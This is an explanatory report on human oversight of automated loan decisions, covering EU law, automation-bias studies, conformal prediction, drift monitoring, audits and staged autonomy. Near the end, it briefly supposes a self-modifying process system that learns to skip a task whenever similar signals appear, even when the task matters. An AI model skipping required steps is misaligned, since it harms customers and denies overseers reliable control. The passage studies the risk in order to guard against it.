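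The bank should also record how often reviews under each rule change the decision. If 300 reviews in a row change nothing, the system may rarely be wrong on such cases, or employees may be approving the applications without reading them. To find out which, the bank can add a few test applications with known errors to the queue.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision to make a follow-up call is unlikely to have such an effect.

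A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Article 22 applies no matter how accurate the decisions are. If a bank's system automatically declines every application on which it is at least 95% confident, those are solely automated decisions, and raising the threshold to 99.9% would not change that. The bank needs one of the three exceptions to make them. Automatic approvals are not exempt, although customers have less reason to contest them.

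A decision can still count as automated when a person takes the final step. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused a woman a loan after it received a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

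The ruling concerned a score from another company, but a bank that scores its own customers faces a related problem. European data protection authorities, in their guidelines on automated decisions, require more than token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that review little more than symbolic. A court might therefore not count an employee who confirms 200 recommendations a day as a human decision-maker.

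In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception has to show that full automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could reasonably make the decision. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could decide. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation by designing a service that depends on it. A bank that advertises loans within a minute would be an example. She works for European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns against the changes.

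The change is not law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text and it takes effect.

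Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. The Act lists systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy as high-risk.

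These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Another part of the omnibus, which is already in force, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* (2026) reports. The December 2027 date applies to credit assessment, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws already cover.

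Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every loan. A gate that escalates doubtful cases could be part of the oversight it requires, since it helps people find the cases that need attention. But the bank must still be able to override decisions above the threshold. A confidence threshold can't replace a person where either article requires one.

### What reviewers do with a recommendation

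Even when the law requires that a reviewer be able to disagree with the system, the reviewer may not notice when to do so. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct assessment.

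| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. With a wrong suggestion, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

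Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, into two groups and gave them six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, and its average diagnostic score was 84.9%. The other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and its average was 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The study is small and a preprint, but it is randomised.

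A gate makes this worse, because it escalates the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the system's recommendation is right for 60% of escalated loan applications, and an employee who doesn't see it decides correctly 80% of the time. If she sees it, she decides correctly in 95% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong, so her overall accuracy falls to 77%. The recommendation helps her in most cases, but she corrects only 50% of the system's errors instead of 80%, and the purpose of the review was to correct those errors.

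Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of handover in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. An AI system sorted photos from wildlife cameras and escalated the ones it was unsure about. The researchers varied whether people saw the system's prediction and whether they were told it had escalated the photo. People were most accurate when they were told about the escalation but didn't see the prediction. Knowing about the escalation may have made them look more carefully, and without the prediction they had no answer to copy. Photos of animals are much simpler than loan files, so a bank should repeat the test with its own cases before relying on the result.

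It also matters whether the person is better than the system at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Very few of these experiments divided cases between people and the AI, as a gate does, but the pattern is another reason not to choose cases for review by the system's confidence alone.

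### Showing uncertainty to people

One remedy is to show the reviewer how sure the system is. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* by asking people to guess from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When people saw the model's confidence, they followed its predictions more often if confidence was high and less often if it was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. The researchers suggest that improving accuracy also depends on whether people know something the model doesn't. If they have only the same profile, a low confidence score gives them reason to distrust the model but no better information to use.

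Intervals can help, but people may misread them. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, found that temperature forecasts with an interval gave people a better idea of what to expect. But some of those who saw the interval as a graphic mistook its ends for the day's high and the night's low. A loan officer might read "7 to 17 days" as the best and worst case, although one loan in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. The system can state that fact in a few words next to the interval.

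In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label images with different kinds of help. On easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the model's single best guess, and sometimes worse. They helped most on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because a gate should escalate unusual cases to a person.

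People may do even better if they have to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found this in an experiment with 2,751 participants, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. But a reviewer then can't correct the system when the set omits the right answer. For a credit decision, this restriction would be hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 14 to let people override the system.

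If the gate escalates every application whose conformal set contains both "accept" and "decline", the set doesn't help the reviewer choose between them, because it is the same in every such case. A set is more informative when there are more options, such as asking for documents, offering a smaller loan or checking for fraud.

### What a handover should contain

One interviewee in Vu and colleagues' study said that for complex decisions, the agent should explain how it reached its decision, what data it used and what the consequences might be, as a colleague asking for advice would. Another wanted only the decision recorded for routine work, but more detail on how the agent reached it as tasks became more complex.

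In her talk at the seminar, Fabiana Fournier of IBM described an experiment in which 50 people judged a language model's explanations of decisions such as loan rejections. Giving the model more knowledge about the process made its explanations seem more faithful to what had happened, but could make them harder to interpret. The experiment measured only people's impressions, not whether the explanations improved their decisions.

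The wish for a full explanation also conflicts with the finding by Bondi and colleagues that people did best without the prediction. The bank can largely resolve this through the order in which it shows things. For an escalated loan application, a handover could work as follows:

1. The reviewer sees why the case is there. "Only 12 similar loans in the log", "the payslip and the bank statement disagree" and "loans above €50,000 need a second signature" call for different work.
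2. She sees the original documents, what is missing from them, which actions are still possible and when she has to decide. She can also phone the customer.
3. She records a first decision before she sees the system's recommendation.
4. She then sees the recommendation with its main reasons, and the uncertainty as a count, such as "5 of 12 similar customers didn't repay".
5. She makes the final decision, which she has the authority and the time to do, and notes what settled it.

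The phone call in the second step may be more useful than the rest, because it can give her information the model never had.

The first decision also makes disagreement useful. Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the system is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 56 of 100 escalated applications and be right on 48 of those, or 86%. In the other 44, the reviewer is right 32 times and the system 12 times. She should usually keep her decision when they disagree, but if the bank can afford a second reviewer for some cases, it should assign one to these.

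Once the outcomes are known, the bank can compare the accuracy of her recorded first and final decisions and the system's recorded recommendations. It can observe repayment only for loans it granted, so it would need a second, independent review of a sample of the applications it rejected. If her final decisions are less accurate than her first ones, the recommendations are misleading her and the bank should stop showing them. If her final decisions are no more accurate than the system's recommendations, the bank is paying for reviews that don't improve the decisions, and it should either give reviewers better information or keep only the reviews that a rule or the law requires.

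## Does the gate still hold when the process changes?

A bank calibrates its gate on last year's loan applications and finds that 3% of the automatic decisions are wrong. In March it launches a loan for solar panels, in April a new rule changes how it assesses affordability, and in May a comparison website starts sending it younger customers. The 3% error rate may not hold for applications affected by these changes. Researchers call such a change in the process *concept drift*.

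Two other problems make drift harder to handle. A decision's outcome may not be known for weeks or months, so errors show up late. The system's own actions also change the data, because once it calls every doubtful customer, the bank no longer sees what those customers would do without a call.

### What drift does to a model

*Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) tested a simple classifier trained on the first part of a process log and never updated. Its accuracy dipped after about 25,000 predictions, recovered to around 70%, then fell so sharply after about 35,000 that its predictions became useless. The researchers found that the fall coincided with a sudden rise in automation, but only by examining data that is unavailable when predictions are made. With retraining and continuous updates, overall accuracy was 69.4%. If the rise in automation caused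 the fall, a company can make its own model obsolete by automating more.

A gate can fail this way without escalating more cases. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise kidney disease in data from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients had it. The models were then applied to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease. The conformal sets were meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients, depending on the model, but for only 21% to 25% of the patients in Boston.

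One model still gave every patient in Boston a single label, so a gate that acts on single-label sets would have handled all of them automatically. The label was correct for 23.7% of them, the same score the model would get by labelling every patient ill. This is an extreme test on small samples, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and were filled in with typical values from India. A new loan product would rarely reduce accuracy as much, but the confidence scores could be just as misleading.

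### Watching new cases before their outcomes arrive

A control chart is a factory tool that plots measurements over time and raises an alarm when one falls outside a limit. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* sets that limit from past cases, without assuming that the measurements follow a bell curve. For loan applications, the method would work as follows:

1. The bank collects calibration cases from a period when the process ran normally.
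2. It gives each case a score for how unusual it is. For a single measurement, such as the loan amount, this can be the distance from the median. For many measurements at once, the bank can train an anomaly detector on other normal cases.
3. It chooses a false alarm rate α and takes the limit from the sorted scores, as split conformal prediction does with errors.
4. It flags each new application whose score exceeds the limit.

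Classical charts allow about one false alarm in 370 cases, and a conformal chart needs at least 370 calibration cases to match that. The bank can also plot each application's conformal p-value and flag those below α. Employees then have one number to watch per application, however many measurements go into it.

The gate can escalate each flagged application, but a single flag is weak evidence of drift. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a bank with 200 applications a day should expect two flags a day even if nothing has changed. Ten flags in one day would suggest that the mix of applications has changed.

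The paper also proposes monitoring the width of the prediction intervals, since a sudden widening could be a sign of trouble before quality drops. That works only if the model's estimate of difficulty rises for unfamiliar cases, which ensembles and learned noise terms don't guarantee. The evidence for the charts comes from simulations of a shift in an average, in which the conformal chart flagged more points than the classical one.

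A chart of the inputs also can't show when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes. If a rival bank cuts its interest rates, customers with the same files as before will start turning down offers. The applications will look normal, and the model's errors will show up only in the outcomes.

### Updating the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the outcomes to correct the intervals continuously. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the error level the system uses for case t. If the interval misses the truth, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The next level is

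αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level settles where about one interval in ten misses.

Because the method keeps correcting itself, its guarantee doesn't need exchangeability or any other assumption about the data. After T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

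(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With these settings, that is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. The guarantee therefore applies to the long run and allows many misses just after a change. A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the interval widths fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. It performed well on all of them, including four on which a fixed error level had clearly failed. One of those was Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

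In a loan process, the same update could make the conformal set include both "accept" and "decline" more often after a run of misses, so the gate would send more cases to a person. A growing review queue can therefore be a sign of drift. But the update controls the overall error rate, so errors could still be concentrated in the cases the system decides alone.

### Outcomes that arrive late

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes drift detectors that monitor a model's error rate in a setting where the true answer to each case arrives before the next case. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a loan's outcome takes longer. Suppose the gate lets the system decide 60 applications a day, each outcome takes 30 days, and the error rate rises from 3% to 9%. The system will make 1,800 decisions, with about 108 extra errors, before the bank sees the outcome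 of the first decision made after the change.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the update when each outcome arrives τ cases late:

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a delay of five cases, the correction for case 6 uses only case 1, and the correction for case 7 uses only case 2. With a delay of τ cases, the method in effect runs τ separate corrections, each using one case in every τ. If they all start at the same level, the worst-case bound is τ times as large as it would be without a delay. For a bank with 20 applications a day and a 30-day wait, τ is 600, and guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target would take about 2.2 million applications, or 300 years.

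Actual performance should be much better than this bound. It also helps to apply each correction when its outcome arrives, as *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) does. In that paper's guarantee, the maximum delay multiplies only certain terms proportional to the step size.

In simulations by El Halabi and Brandt, delay made no difference when errors were independent of each other. After sudden shifts, longer delays generally led to deeper drops in coverage, but not always to slower recovery. After the largest shift in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. This may be because El Halabi and Brandt used the simulated results to choose the best step size for each delay, which a bank can't do in advance.

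They argue that delay matters mainly relative to how long a disturbance lasts. If two loan officers are ill for a week and outcomes take four weeks to arrive, the intervals will widen after the officers return. The ratio of delay to persistence explained the results much better than delay alone when errors faded gradually, but hardly better when the average error jumped between two levels.

Late outcomes can also bias the error estimate. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), they slow the detection of a problem but leave the paper's guarantee intact, provided that the lateness does not depend on the outcome. For loans it does, because a default can show up in the third month but full repayment only at the end. Early outcomes therefore include too many defaults, a bias like the one from calibrating on the applications that finish first. The bank should use an outcome with a fixed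 date, such as default within 12 months, and wait for that date in every case.

### Retraining and forgetting

An alarm doesn't always mean the bank should retrain its model. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) gives an example in which a process changes for a single case and then changes back. A model that ignores the change makes one poor prediction, while a model that adapts immediately has to adapt back and is less accurate overall. So it makes sense to tighten the gate first, which is easy to reverse, and to retrain only if the change lasts.

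Retraining also requires deciding how much of the old log to keep. *Event Stream-Based Process Discovery using Abstract Representations* (2017) simulated a process that gradually gave way to a new one, starting at event 6,415. The software, which builds a process model from a stream of events, had discarded all traces of the old process by about event 15,000, or by about event 30,000 with a larger memory setting.

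A shorter window adapts faster but also discards rare cases, such as the dozen loans with an unusual purpose. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) bases the window size, the number of events kept, on how complex the process is. In a simulated drift towards a more complex process, the average window grew from 9.3 events before the drift to 11.3 during it and 13.3 afterwards. Windows this small suit discovering simple process models, but a bank needs far more data to estimate default rates.

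### When the system's own actions change the data

Suppose 70% of a group of doubtful customers would not sign without a call, and the model correctly predicts 70%. The system calls everyone whose predicted chance of not signing exceeds 60%, and the calls reduce the share who don't sign to 50%. An analyst who then checks calibration compares the predicted 70% with the observed 50% and concludes that the model is too pessimistic.

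If the bank retrains the model on the new log, the model will predict a 50% chance that these customers fail to sign. That is below the threshold, so the system stops calling them and 70% again fail to sign. The bank can't detect the mistake from the log of the period when the system called everyone, because that log lacks overlap. To keep the comparison possible, the bank has to randomly leave some of these customers uncalled.

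The bank never observes whether declined applicants would have repaid, which leaves a similar gap. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the problem of *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines both problems, because a policy can influence how people behave as well as which outcomes the bank sees. The paper calls it naive to train only on accepted cases.

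Statistical corrections often can't make up for the missing outcomes of declined applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that they can fail even when the log records everything that influenced the decisions. A common correction gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble declined ones. It can't work for a kind of applicant the bank always declined, because no similar applicants were accepted.

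Disagreement among employees can help, because a lenient loan officer accepts some applicants whom a strict one would decline. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to estimate outcomes that would go unobserved under a single decision rule. A bank that replaces ten loan officers with one gate loses this source of information.

### Random audits

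An audit avoids the long wait for outcomes. The bank draws a random sample of automatic decisions, including declined applications, and an employee decides each case again without seeing the system's decision. If 300 audited decisions contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, by the same binomial calculation used to test a threshold.

But requiring a perfect record would fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would complete 300 audits without an error only 22% of the time. Three errors in 800 audits support the same 1% limit as none in 300. If auditors miss 30% of errors, 300 clean audits support a limit of only 1.4%. For loans that default years later, auditors can only judge whether the decision was reasonable.

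The sample has to be random, because employees who choose the cases themselves will tend to pick the suspicious ones. The bank can still sample some decisions at a higher rate than others. It could audit one in ten decisions just above the threshold and one in a hundred of the rest, then count each error in the first group as ten and each error in the second as a hundred. For the same effort, this usually finds more errors than auditing every decision at the same rate.

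If the bank recalculates the limit every day and reacts to the worst result, it will eventually get a false alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* treats repeated checks as a series of bets. To test whether the error rate exceeds 2%, the bank could start with €1 of imaginary money and multiply it by 4.92 after each error and by 0.92 after each correct decision. If the rate is 2% or lower, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most 5%. If the rate is 10%, the money reaches €20 after roughly 40 audits. A long run of correct decisions uses up nearly all the money, so the bank should restart the test regularly and accept a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

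### What exploration costs

Audits can check decisions, but to learn what an untried action would have done, the system has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action other than the one it currently rates best. Suppose each call to a doubtful customer costs €10 and raises the chance of a loan worth €400 to the bank by 20 percentage points, for a net gain of €70. If the system would otherwise call 5,000 such customers a year, leaving a random 5% uncalled costs €17,500. The bank can then estimate how often such customers sign without a call, to within about 6 percentage points.

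Exploring loan decisions is much more expensive. If a good loan earns €400 and a default loses €2,000, lending to 100 applicants with a 60% chance of repaying would lose about €56,000. About 40 of them would also default, which can harm them for years. *Active learning* reduces the number of experiments by choosing the cases the model can learn most from. The bank should explore where epistemic uncertainty is high and the answer could change a decision, and avoid cases where the outcome is mostly chance.

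*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies the trade-off between the cost of exploration and how quickly exploration corrects biased data. It adds intermediate actions, which cost less but give noisier information. For example, a bank could lend €1,500 to an applicant it declined for €15,000. That limits the loss, although someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one. For some decisions even this risk is too great, and the bank then has to accept the uncertainty and escalate to a person.

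### Systems that revise the process

The changes discussed so far came from outside the system, but the seminar's working group on uncertainty also considered systems that change the process themselves. *Toward Self-Modifying Autonomous Business Process Systems*, by Elyasaf, Metzger and colleagues, distinguishes *adaptation*, which changes how one running case proceeds, from *evolution*, which changes the process for all future cases. In its example of adaptation, a warehouse robot breaks down at Christmas and the other robots drive around it. The process evolves when engineers later notice that robots tend to fail after about 1,000 picks and introduce an inspection after every 900. The group expects that an advanced system could eventually learn and introduce such a rule by itself.

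They describe three challenges for such systems. The first is oversight, including who approves a new rule and how anyone can tell whether it worked when people no longer routinely check outcomes. The second is continuous learning. If skipping a task was harmless in a busy week, the system may learn to skip it whenever similar signals appear, even when the task matters. The third is measuring uncertainty and communicating it to the people responsible.

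Judging whether a change worked is especially hard because bad results often prompt the change. If a system revises the process after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better even if the revision did nothing. The bank can isolate the revision's effect by applying the new rule to a random half of cases and comparing the halves.

Confidence learned under the old process doesn't carry over to the revised one. Suppose 2% of a bank's loans below €5,000 default, and the system decides that such loans no longer need a payslip check. Every loan in the log went through that check, which kept out applicants who overstated their income. If one in 20 new borrowers has overstated their income, and 40% of those default, the overall default rate rises to 3.9%. The model will still predict 2%, with narrow intervals, because the log contains thousands of apparently similar cases. More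 people may also overstate their income once they learn that nobody checks.

Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues report in *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* that research has focused on unknown values within a model, such as how often a component fails, and much less on whether the model represents the situation adequately. Removing the payslip check causes the second kind of problem, because the old model was built only from loans that had been checked. The bank needs new calibration cases from the revised process before it can rely on the model at the gate again.

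### Widening autonomy in stages

The working group's autonomy levels describe how much a system does by itself, but not what evidence should be required before it does more. A bank could use audits to set that requirement. In this hypothetical scheme, each type of loan moves through the stages separately.

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Records its decision, while employees decide every case without seeing it | 60 randomly chosen decisions above the threshold without an error (upper limit about 5%) |
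| Limited | Decides small loans with good support in the log; employees audit one in five | 300 audits without an error, or three errors in 800 (upper limit about 1%), and outcomes that match the predictions |
| Wide | Decides every case that passes the gate and is within its frame; employees audit one in 50 | – |

Small loans may be easier than large ones, so the bank should run a separate trial on large loans before the system moves to the wide stage. It also has to decide in advance when to narrow the system's autonomy again:

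- If the audit test reaches its alarm level, that type of loan goes back one stage.
- If the control chart flags far more applications than usual, the gate escalates the affected kind until somebody finds the cause.
- If the bank changes the model, a data source or the process itself, the affected cases go back to the trial stage, whoever made the change.
- If employees stop doing the audits, the system loses the wide stage, because nobody knows its current error rate.

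Narrowing should need less evidence than widening, since a few weeks of extra reviews usually cost less than hundreds of undetected errors. But narrowing requires enough reviewers. If the system handles 500 applications a day and the remaining employees can review 100, sending everything back to them would create a backlog within days and encourage careless approvals. The bank needs to keep enough trained staff for the largest group of cases it might have to take back at once, or be prepared to take in fewer applications until the system has passed its tests again.
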